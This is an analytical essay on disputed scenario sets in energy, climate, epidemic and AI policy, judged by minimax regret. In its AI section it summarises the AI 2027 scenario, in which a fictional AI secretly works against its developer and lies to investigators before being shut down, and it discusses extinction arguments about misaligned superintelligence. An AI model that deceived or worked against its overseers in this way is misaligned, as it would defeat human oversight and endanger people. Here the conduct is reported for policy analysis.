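The Panel of Technical Experts is one possible remedy for a one-sided table, because its members question the operator while the analysis is still under way and publish their objections. They number their recommendations and follow them up in later reports. The panel made 107 recommendations before 2026 and says that the operator has acted on most of them.

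The clearest change is in how interconnectors are counted. In 2014, National Grid mostly counted their capacity as zero. For the winter of 2030–31, the Panel of Technical Experts recommends counting 62% of the capacity of the cables to Ireland, 75% for Norway and 71% for the other countries. This shows that a reviewed process can move a long way from its starting assumption, but it doesn't prove that zero was wrong for 2018–19, because the cables, markets and power stations have changed since then.

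The Panel of Technical Experts, however, has no remit to comment on value for money or to decide how much capacity to buy. In 2014 its main objection did not stop the minister from choosing the top of the range. The panel also has little time and depends on the operator, the government and the regulator for much of its information. In 2025 other government work delayed the operator's analysis, and the panel says it had to put off most questions of method until the following year.

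Newbery and Grubb wanted a stronger remedy, an independent body able to do the modelling itself. They thought an operator advising the government would tend to be too cautious, because a shortage would damage its reputation while consumers would pay for nearly any precaution. Separating NESO from National Grid only partly addresses this concern, because NESO is independent of the company that owns the network but people would still blame it for a blackout.

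### Incentives and intent

The Panel of Technical Experts has described this incentive repeatedly. Its 2026 report says that NESO "bears none of the costs of over-procurement", while a blackout would damage its reputation. The panel therefore presumes that any operator would naturally buy slightly too much, and tries to correct for this by questioning assumptions. It also says it has no evidence that NESO has "substantially exploited its privileged position".

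These two statements are compatible, because an incentive can exist without anyone deliberately acting on it. The 2014 record is consistent with National Grid leaning towards caution. It left out most imports, treated rare cold winters as full scenarios, and tested a low-wind case but no high-wind case. Each choice made the target larger or removed a reason to make it smaller. The Panel of Technical Experts also suspected that National Grid's demand forecasts might be unintentionally biased upwards. It saw the opposite temptation for the government, whose own scenario had lower demand because it assumed more success in saving energy.

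Other facts fit poorly with a plan to inflate the target. National Grid had a separate profit-making business that ran interconnectors, and the Panel of Technical Experts notes that this business had a strong incentive for them to be valued highly. If the whole company had followed its commercial interests, it might have argued for counting more imports. The £17,000 figure, which also raised the target, came from the government and the regulator.

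The positions on interconnectors have since reversed. In both 2025 and 2026, NESO's central estimates of what the cables could supply were, on average, higher than the panel's recommendations. The panel's position is now the more cautious one, because counting on less from the cables means buying more from elsewhere.

Drafts in which sensitivities disappeared after the first results might be evidence of strategic framing. The panel saw the work in progress each year and reports nothing like this, but it wouldn't necessarily know why National Grid preferred zero imports to 50%.

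## Disputed scenario sets in business, energy, climate and epidemic planning

The British electricity case is unusual because officials published a regret calculation that outsiders could rerun. In most scenario disputes, nobody calculates regret. A company, committee or agency publishes a handful of futures, and governments, investors and journalists use them as they like. People still argue about who chose the futures and which ones are missing, because many later decisions are made without questioning the published set.

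### Shell's good and bad futures

In the 1960s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell used a computer model to forecast five years ahead, and it predicted steady growth. In 1967 two of them, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that looked ahead to 2000, partly to test whether growth could go on forever. Herman Kahn, a former nuclear scientist, ran the exercise at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

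Shell's version had two futures. In the "Belle Epoque", trade is free, raw materials stay plentiful and multinational companies dominate world industry. In the "world of internal contradictions", oil-producing countries hold back supply, Western governments respond with controls, and the oil companies decline and die as the big coal companies had.

Shell's scenarios are usually described as a planning aid. Wack claimed in 1985 that the Rapids, a set of scenarios from 1972, had let Shell foresee the jump in oil prices after the 1973 Arab embargo. Vecchiato's long case study of the company also examines how scenarios change what managers believe and therefore where they invest.

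In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2021) draws on Wack's papers to argue that Shell also used scenarios to influence the world around it. Its planners concluded from the 1967 exercise that the company had to cultivate governments more carefully. Shell showed its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. By the 1980s it saw top managers in the Gulf states' national oil companies as a new audience and hoped to write scenarios with them.

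In set after set, Andersson finds the same contrast between a harmonious world run through markets and a chaotic one dominated by states. This contrast leaves out a future in which governments take firm control of oil and things go well. The scenario papers from before the late 1980s also contain almost nothing on the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. Shell's planners wrote a confidential report on the greenhouse effect in 1988, but it isn't among the scenario papers.

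Shell treated government control of oil as a scenario because the company couldn't decide it, but it was an option for a minister reading the same document, and Shell had already attached a bad outcome to it. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that control over a scenario depends on who is deciding. The world's governments together have a lot of influence over emissions, while a single business has little or none. A set of scenarios that makes sense for the company that wrote it can therefore prejudge the choice for someone else.

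Shell's own planning papers describe the scenarios as a way to cultivate good relations with governments, which is good evidence that Shell meant them for outsiders as well as managers. The evidence that they worked is much thinner, and Andersson doesn't identify a policy that a government changed because of them. She also says the archive neither shows that Shell tried to dismiss early warnings about climate change nor rules it out.

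Shell's planners had fallen out with management by the 1980s, partly because the planners thought the scenarios showed that dependence on cheap fossil fuels was ending, so they were not simply writing what the company wanted to hear.

In 2008 Shell published two energy scenarios running to 2050. In Scramble, countries compete for supplies and put off dealing with emissions. In Blueprints, which Shell said it preferred, local efforts to save energy and cut emissions spread and join up. Readers can allow for an author's preference more easily when it is stated than when it shows only in how unpleasant the alternative is.

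### Calling a worst case business as usual

In the early 2010s, climate researchers designed a set of representative concentration pathways (RCPs) so that research groups could run their climate models on the same futures. Each describes a different build-up of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In the highest, RCP8.5, people burn far more fossil fuel, especially coal, and the world warms by around 5°C by 2100.

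Modelling experts told Harvey (2026), for *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome. It was largely a thought exercise that policymakers could use to design plans that would withstand the worst that climate change might do. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compared it to buying insurance.

Many people nonetheless presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies focused on it, and that people often called it "business as usual", a phrase that suggests the world will end up there without a concerted effort to cut emissions. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one, and argued that existing trends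 pointed to about 3°C of warming.

The label matters because studies of climate policy measure its benefit as the damage it prevents compared with a baseline. Holding warming to 2°C prevents much more damage if the world was heading for 5°C than if it was heading for 3°C. But a high baseline also means more emissions to cut, which makes the target look more expensive, so the mistake doesn't consistently help one side.

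Defenders of RCP8.5 disagreed about what they were defending. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was concerned about how people would use the argument. Hausfather had published an earlier version with the Breakthrough Institute, and its founder, Ted Nordhaus, relied on that version in a newspaper article that Mann considered highly dismissive of the need for rapid emissions cuts. This worry may have been justified, but it has no bearing on whether RCP8.5 was the most likely future.

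Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) made the most direct defence of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions to date were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that the scenario was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because a running total changes slowly, so pathways that differ enormously by 2100 can look alike for the first decade or two. When researchers applied the same approach to the next generation of scenarios, two of the middle ones matched near-term emissions much better than the highest did. The claim about mid-century matters more, because a planner deciding on a bridge or a reservoir may care more about 2050 than 2100. That claim also depends on what one expects governments to do.

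### Who retired RCP8.5

Every few years an international committee designs new scenarios for the climate models that feed into reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee chose the latest set. The committee met in Reading in June 2023, presented its first ideas in two webinars, sent a draft to about 80 advisers, and opened a later draft to comments from scientists and other users. The set had to be small because climate models take a lot of computing time to run.

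The committee dropped the successor to RCP8.5, which had similar emissions, as "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. Detlef van Vuuren, who heads the committee, told Harvey that the decision had not been certain in advance and that some researchers had expected a higher top scenario. The new top scenario reaches the old one's level of warming about 50 years later.

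The central estimate of warming by 2100 in the highest scenario fell from 4.6°C to 3.3°C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* (2026), an explainer from an association of modelling groups, says warming in the new high scenario could still exceed 4°C, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. At the low end, no scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century, because emissions haven't fallen fast enough.

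Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is "a subjective judgment" and that futures outside their range might happen. They decline to give probabilities because the methods for estimating them require judgements that many researchers don't share. They also assume that climate change does no damage to the economies in their scenarios, which matters most in the hottest ones.

Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so they need at least a rough idea of the odds to decide which futures to exclude. Morris criticises the wider reluctance to publish likelihoods, saying that it left users to judge the odds themselves, which made RCP8.5 easy to misunderstand.

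For a government using minimax regret, retiring RCP8.5 matters more than the argument over its label, because the label doesn't enter the calculation. When the choice is a single number, such as the height of a sea wall, the lowest and highest scenarios usually determine the result. The committee narrowed the range at both ends, so the recommended height could change.

Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) recount in *On the death of RCP8.5*. The committee's reasons don't support that. It said the high path *had become* implausible, partly because of cheap renewables and climate policy, which were much weaker reasons when researchers designed RCP8.5. The post shows the risk of calling a scenario a baseline. People who had heard for years that RCP8.5 was the expected future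 could easily take its removal as an admission of error.

### The scenario the International Energy Agency dropped and restored

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. Governments and investors use the report widely. It contains several scenarios, and the agency says that none is a forecast. The dispute is about whether they should include a future in which governments do nothing beyond what is already law.

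The International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario counted only policies already in place. The agency dropped it in 2020, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. That left the Stated Policies Scenario as the least ambitious in its World Energy Outlook. This scenario also counts measures that governments say they intend to take, if the agency judges they are likely to follow through. By 2024, it showed world demand for coal, oil and gas each peaking before 2030.

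The International Energy Agency (IEA) brought back the Current Policies Scenario in November 2025. Evans and Nam (2025) describe the new set of scenarios in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*.

| Scenario | What governments do | Oil demand | Warming by 2100 | In 2024? | In 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Keep existing laws and add nothing | 11% above today's level in 2050 | 2.9°C | No | Yes |
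| Stated Policies | Carry out plans the agency finds credible | Peaks around 2030 | 2.5°C | Yes | Yes |
| Announced Pledges | Meet every climate pledge in full | Not published in 2025 | Not published in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Net Zero by 2050 | Whatever it takes to reach the 1.5°C goal | Falls fast | 1.5°C, after a higher peak | Yes | Yes |

The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* repeats the American group's complaint that the 2024 outlook had no scenario for the path the world was on. The Trump administration had been making similar complaints. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States would either reform the way the agency operates or leave it. The Washington Examiner's *The International Energy Agency gets realistic* (2025) credits this remark with bringing the scenario back. Evans and Nam note that the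 United States pays 14% of the agency's budget. They also cite a Politico report that some Republicans blamed the agency's forecasts of an early peak for discouraging investment in fossil fuels.

The IEA denied that it had introduced the scenario in response to US pressure (The Irish Times, *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change*, 2025). Its head, Fatih Birol, explained that governments' policies now "diverge substantially" (New Energy World, 2025). The agency's announcement, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), says that no single storyline can describe the future of energy.

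The timing and the money both fit the first account. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, says outright that Wright forced the change. Opponents of the scenario agree. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, accused Trump of pressing the agency to revive a "zombie scenario", as Beer (2025) reports in *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*. But both sides had a reason to say so, since Wright's supporters wanted to credit him and Hare wanted to undermine the result.

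Events between 2020 and 2025 also support the agency's account. The 2025 outlook lists major new policies in 48 countries, including the new direction in the United States, and notes that some national climate commitments had weakened. Birol also said that climate change was slipping rapidly down the international energy agenda. Even without pressure, the agency might have found a future without further policy easier to imagine than before. Both explanations could be true, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

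### Whether the restored scenario belongs in the set

Wright's motives don't settle whether the Current Policies Scenario should be included. Suppose a government is deciding whether to approve an oil field that would pump until 2050. If demand peaks around 2030 in every scenario, refusing the field will seldom look like a serious mistake. The Current Policies Scenario adds a future in which refusing might be a serious mistake. Under minimax regret, that future should be included if it is plausible, even if it is unlikely.

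Evans and Nam doubt that the Current Policies Scenario is plausible. In it, Japan and South Korea fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, China abandons its provincial targets for clean power, and electric cars never rise above their present low share of sales in India and the United States. Any one of these could happen, but the scenario requires all of them at once, along with many similar failures. The net-zero scenario, on the other hand, requires a long run of successes, including the use of carbon removal technologies unproven at large scale. The agency keeps it in the set to describe what reaching that goal would require.

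American critics of the IEA who wanted more investment in oil and gas also used the phrase "business as usual", for what they called the likely scenario. The IEA had warned in advance against describing the Current Policies Scenario that way, because new technologies are already spreading fast in some parts of the energy system, and business as usual there would mean continued change. The warning may not have reached many readers. The agency discussed the scenario before Stated Policies and put it first in the data tables.

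The agency also left the Announced Pledges Scenario out of the 2025 set, saying it would publish the scenario once it had a fuller picture of countries' new pledges. That reason is credible, because many governments had missed the deadline for submitting pledges. But the set available in November 2025 had added a scenario with less climate policy while leaving out one with more.

Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that the 2026 outlook keeps the Current Policies Scenario, updated to include policies that governments had implemented by August 2026. That scenario still leads to about 2.9°C of warming, compared with 2.5°C under Stated Policies. The agency also added a case in which countries respond more strongly to the 2026 energy crisis by speeding up electrification.

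### Omicron and the questions ministers ask

In December 2021, as the Omicron variant of Covid-19 spread through Britain, the journalist Fraser Nelson publicly asked the epidemiologist Graham Medley why modellers had not included a scenario in which Omicron was milder. Medley, who chaired the group of modellers advising the government, answered that modellers generally work on the questions decision-makers ask.

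This is a reasonable description of the job. Modellers had little time that month, and ministers most urgently needed to know how bad things could get. It also keeps scientists from setting policy by choosing what to study.

A government deciding whether to impose restrictions can make two mistakes. It can wait when the wave is severe or restrict when the wave is mild, and a comparison without a mild scenario misses the harm from the second mistake. Suppose restrictions score 40 in a severe wave and 50 in a mild one, while waiting scores 0 and 100. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best score in a scenario. With only the severe wave in the table, restrictions have no regret. With both waves, their largest regret is 50, against 40 for waiting, so minimizing the largest regret favors waiting. These numbers are invented, and with others restrictions would still have the smaller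 regret, but a minister who never sees the mild case can't tell which is true.

Medley's answer doesn't show that ministers wanted a reason for restrictions, since a client may ask only about the bad outcomes without having a preferred policy in mind. The government didn't tighten the rules in England any further that winter, so the missing scenario didn't determine the decision.

### Four mechanisms

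The four disputes involve different ways of influencing a set, and they don't all affect a regret calculation.

| Mechanism | Where it occurred | Effect on minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a baseline | RCP8.5 and the Current Policies Scenario as "business as usual" | None, unless readers then ignore the other futures |
| Omitting a future | The IEA's outlooks from 2020 to 2024 | Can change the verdict if the missing future is decisive |
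| Preferring one future | Shell in 2008 | None directly, but it can affect which options people consider |
| Letting the client define the set | Omicron modelling in 2021 | Depends on what the client asks |

The IEA case could belong in either of two rows, depending on why the agency restored the Current Policies Scenario. If its assessment of governments had changed, it was correcting an omission. If it acted because a member that pays 14% of its budget insisted, a client defined the scenario set, though the set may still be better as a result.

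Outsiders can challenge a label or a stated preference by reading the published document, as Hausfather and Peters did with RCP8.5. To spot an omitted scenario, they must already know what could have been included. A client's influence is the hardest to check because the evidence is in the request the modellers received. The Omicron exchange is informative mainly because Medley answered the question in public.

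## Futures offered in AI policy arguments

People who argue about AI policy mostly publish stories, essays and plans, each based on a view of how AI will go. Readers can test any of them by asking which of the five futures in the AI table it includes, which it leaves out, and which policy benefits from the omission.

None of the documents uses the five futures, so the matching is this author's own. The payoffs are still the invented ones, so a verdict shows only the direction in which an omission shifts the result. The first thing to check is usually whether a document includes both Severe and Rivalry, because those two rows determine the result in the full table.

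### AI 2027 and its two endings

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a later interview with Kokotajlo, millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has an AI called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against the company. A Chinese rival is two months behind. Someone leaks a memo about the danger, and the story splits when a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

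In the "race" ending, the company carries on and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the system down. Its replacement speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead. The president then gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Talks with China produce nothing, but by January 2028 the company has a system it can trust. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

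The two endings of AI 2027 show the results of two options, racing and slowing, in roughly the same scenario, in which Agent-4 is hostile and the rival is close. AI 2027 therefore amounts to a table with two columns for the options and one row for the scenario, which is nearest to Severe. With only one row, every decision rule picks the option with the higher payoff, which here is slowing.

Unlike the reader, the committee in the story doesn't know that Agent-4 is hostile. Its evidence is circumstantial, and the tests that raised the alarm are known to give false positives. To compare regrets, the committee would need a second row in which the alarm is false and slowing down gives up the lead for nothing. The nearest row in the AI table is Rivalry, where Gated scores 50 points less than Accelerate. With these scores, slowing down has the smaller maximum regret only if it beats racing by more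 than 50 points when Agent-4 is hostile.

That gap depends on how believable the slowdown ending is. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the site of MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path. It argues that the slowdown ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles". If so, the slowdown in the story is hardly better than racing, and the case for a full stop is stronger. In the AI table, Pause overtakes Gated once Gated's payoff in Severe falls below 15.

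AI Futures Project has responded to the suspicion that it wrote *AI 2027* to win an argument. It calls the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and says its goal was predictive accuracy. The group wrote the race ending first, one period at a time, then threw the draft away and did it again. It added the hopeful branch afterwards, and says this was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point. It also denies hoping that the scenario will become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

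This convincingly explains why Easy and Modest are missing, since someone writing out a single best guess has no reason to include them. It doesn't make the scenario a fair basis for a decision, though, and the text doesn't claim that it is. The text describes the scenario as one of many possible futures. It also says openly that slowing is the better of the two choices, while rejecting much else that happens in the slowdown branch.

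### How the forecast has fared

A government could stop considering the future described in AI 2027 if events had already refuted it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Scores on a standard programming test rose more slowly than expected, and OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster. The paper moved the leap from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

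The scenario gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but its authors later estimated the real gap at zero to two months. This error matters for policy because a company that is barely ahead loses its lead as soon as it slows down, which makes a voluntary slowdown harder than it was in the scenario.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved the other way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the extra speed due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately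 slows development, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They call for a pause or a much slower pace.

Others interpreted that autumn's developments differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI to argue that the tasks it completes there are far shorter than AI 2027 projected, and that the gap is widening. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi thinks the November update points in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He considers a plan bad if it assumes superintelligence will arrive later than that, and equally bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

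Zvi's last point is close to the reasoning behind minimax regret, and it doesn't need a settled date. A fast, dangerous takeoff only has to be plausible to be included as a row, and forecasters who say 40% and 60% agree that it is. The grades also cover only the pace of progress. The story splits in October 2027, so nothing so far tests what a misaligned system would do or whether slowing down would stop it, which are the questions that matter most for policy.

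### When every other future drops out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, make the strongest case for restriction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose the goals that result, so a system much smarter than people would pursue goals nobody intended and use resources that people need to live. They say this would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the first failure.

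This argument uses only Severe. If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, every option is equally bad when a rival refuses to slow down, so Rivalry adds no regret to any of them. Removing Rivalry from the AI table still leaves Gated ahead, with a largest regret of 50 against 60 for Pause, because Pause gives up so much in Easy. The argument therefore also needs Easy to be impossible, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares spend so much effort arguing that current methods can't produce a safe superintelligence. Without Easy and Rivalry, Pause comes out ahead, with a largest regret of 20 against 50 for Gated, which scores 30 in Severe where Pause scores 80.

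One answer to the charge of ignoring other futures is that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path isn't. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water, but the ice will melt. That kind of prediction is only as good as the theory behind it. Physicists have tested their theory of melting on real ice many times, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence on which to test a theory of how it would behave.

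AI Futures Project also moved from forecasting to advocacy with *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly instead of racing in secret.

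A deal like this removes Rivalry, because the rival has agreed to slow down. Whether it is fair to leave Rivalry out depends on the reader. The two governments together can choose a deal, but Washington alone can't choose China's consent, so for Washington that consent is part of the future. The group calls its plan plausible enough to aim for. In AI 2027, by the same group, the talks with China fail.

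AI 2040 also changes the payoffs in the good futures. Rodriguez and Cox report that the slowdown would still involve economic growth roughly doubling every year, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Suppose this slowdown counts as a version of Pause, though people disagree about what that word covers. If Rivalry is left out, Pause's largest regret is 60, in Easy. Raising its payoff there from 40 to 55 cuts that regret to 45 and Pause beats Gated, so the growth estimate supports the argument as much as the extinction risk does.

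In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040, a reader argued that limits on giant data centers might not avert extinction, because researchers will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A reply quoted parts of the plan meant to slow research on methods too. The reader still wanted penalties for spreading new knowledge, which the plan does not include.

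### Losing to China, and cures that come late

Advocates of acceleration rely mainly on Rivalry and Easy. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which compares AI to the space race and promises a new golden age if the United States wins. The plan tells agencies to remove rules that slow companies down.

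Accelerate has zero regret when the table contains only Easy and Rivalry, against 50 for Gated and 65 for Pause. The White House plan also includes something like Correctable, since it proposes remedies for harms that people can find and fix. It directs the government to test leading models for national security risks, screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and fund research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them. Accelerate still has the lowest regret with Correctable added, at 20. Another option would do better only if the set contained a future in which dangerous systems arrive too fast for the tests to help.

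Vance answered the charge of one-sidedness by saying that safety concerns still count, but focus matters. That is reasonable in a speech, but a regret table either includes a future in full or leaves it out. Semafor reports that accelerationists criticized AI 2040 more directly, dismissing the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity as a "doomer" notion. But an outcome only has to be plausible, not inevitable, to belong in a regret table.

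The argument from delayed cures can hold even when the comparison includes Severe. The investor Marc Andreessen made a crude version of it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that slowing AI would cause deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, developed it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Nearly everyone alive today will die of aging or disease without some medical revolution, so he concludes that people now living should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe to get one. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, not those of the future generations that extinction would prevent.

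Bostrom concludes that, under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full. Acceleration advocates usually draw a different conclusion. The result from the AI table is loosely similar to Bostrom's. With only Easy and Severe included, Gated has the lowest regret at 50, against 60 for Pause and 80 for Accelerate. Bostrom uses probabilities instead of regret, so the agreement is only suggestive. His paper shows that an advocate who values speed can include the catastrophe in the table and argue about the payoffs.

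### Rejecting the shared premise

Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Vance all expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts gradual change mainly because three things happen at different speeds. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and then people and organizations change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly without people changing how they work any faster. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. The paper also notes that 40% of American adults had used generative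 AI by August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore include Modest and Correctable and reject Easy. They discuss Severe, but as a "speculative" risk, meaning one that further research might show to be zero. They expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem.

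With only Modest and Correctable in the set, Gated has the lowest regret in the AI table, at 10, against 20 for each of the others. But Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the payoffs too. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology, because limiting who may build powerful models concentrates the market and leaves society with a single point of failure. Suppose that lowers Gated's payoff in Modest from 50 to 35 and Pause's from 40 to 30. Accelerate would then have the lowest regret, at 20, against 25 for Gated and 30 for Pause.

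The policy section of "AI as Normal Technology" reads much like a discussion of regret, because each policy it compares fails in the future that the other was designed for. Restricting access to powerful AI might contain a superintelligence but would worsen the ordinary risks. Encouraging open models would reduce those risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. "AI as Normal Technology" rejects a compromise between the two. It also rejects relying on probabilities, since no record of similar events and no precise model supports them. It recommends starting with "no regret" policies that help in either case, such as reporting rules for accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It also cautiously supports open models and wide access, with readiness to change course.

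The treatment of Severe matters at this last step. The paper concedes that open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and nobody can recall a model after publishing it. If Severe belongs in the set of scenarios, that policy may have a very large regret, and readiness to change course wouldn't reduce it much. Calling the risk speculative doesn't justify leaving Severe out, because a speculative risk may still be real.

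Advocates of restriction make the opposite omission. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that if AI brings only a few neat innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". One reader asked about the downsides of being wrong in that way, since Narayanan and Kapoor think the right preparations are quite different if AI turns out to be normal. Alexander's attitude is safe in the AI table, because the Pause option has a regret of only 20 in the Modest scenario. It would not be safe if a decade of tight control over AI did as much damage as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The two sides disagree about whether AI is dangerous and about how much harm a mistaken slowdown would do, but the disagreement about slowdowns gets little attention.

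Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay sets out a worldview and doesn't try to rebut every counterargument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they respond to critics who accept their economics but not their view of safety. They argue that governments can either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Narayanan is more reassuring about current preparation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank event, where he writes, "We have work to do but we’re on track."

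### Official sets

Governments and institutes that publish several futures cover more possibilities, but they disagree about what should vary between those futures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts with backing from some 30 countries, reviews the evidence and concludes that by 2030 AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. It makes no policy recommendations. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, similarly used evidence and expert judgment in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) to describe four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

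These sets favor neither side, but they lack the detail needed to fill in a payoff table. If progress accelerates, the result could be Easy, Severe or Rivalry, where the Accelerate policy scores 100, 0 and 90. An analyst who wants one row for fast progress might average the three, which gives Accelerate 63, Gated 47 and Pause 48. If Modest stands in for the slower paths, Accelerate then has a maximum regret of 0, compared with 17 for Gated and 20 for Pause. Averaging hides the disaster in Severe and treats the three futures as equally likely, an assumption that minimax regret was supposed to avoid. An official who uses a speed-only set therefore has to split the fast path by what goes right or wrong, and no neutral source does this for her.

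The British Government Office for Science built five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) by varying five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The five scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, differ mainly in how fast AI improves and who ends up in charge.

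| Future in the AI table | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | No close match | No close match |
| Modest | AI Disappoints | Plateau |
| Correctable | AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West" | No close match |
| Severe | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-off |
| Rivalry | No close match | Arms Race |
| Unclear | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Big AI, Diplomacy |
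| **Verdict on the matched rows** | **Pause** | **Gated** |

The British set favors Pause because it leaves out both futures in which stopping is a serious mistake. The office wrote the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them, not to campaign for a pause, and uncomfortable futures make better tests than pleasant ones. The result also depends on how the Knife Edge scenario is classified. In that scenario, very capable systems spread quickly and nobody can be sure they are safe. If they turn out to be safe, the scenario belongs under Easy, and Gated wins.

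The think tank's set gives the same result as the full table because it includes matches for both Severe and Rivalry. How one classifies Big AI and Diplomacy doesn't matter as long as their regrets don't exceed those in the other rows. Diplomacy has the same problem as AI 2040, though, because the large powers can choose whether to cooperate.

### Assumptions that act as scenarios

Economists who model AI policy usually write equations instead of listing scenarios, and an assumption in those equations can exclude a possible future, just as omitting it from a list would.

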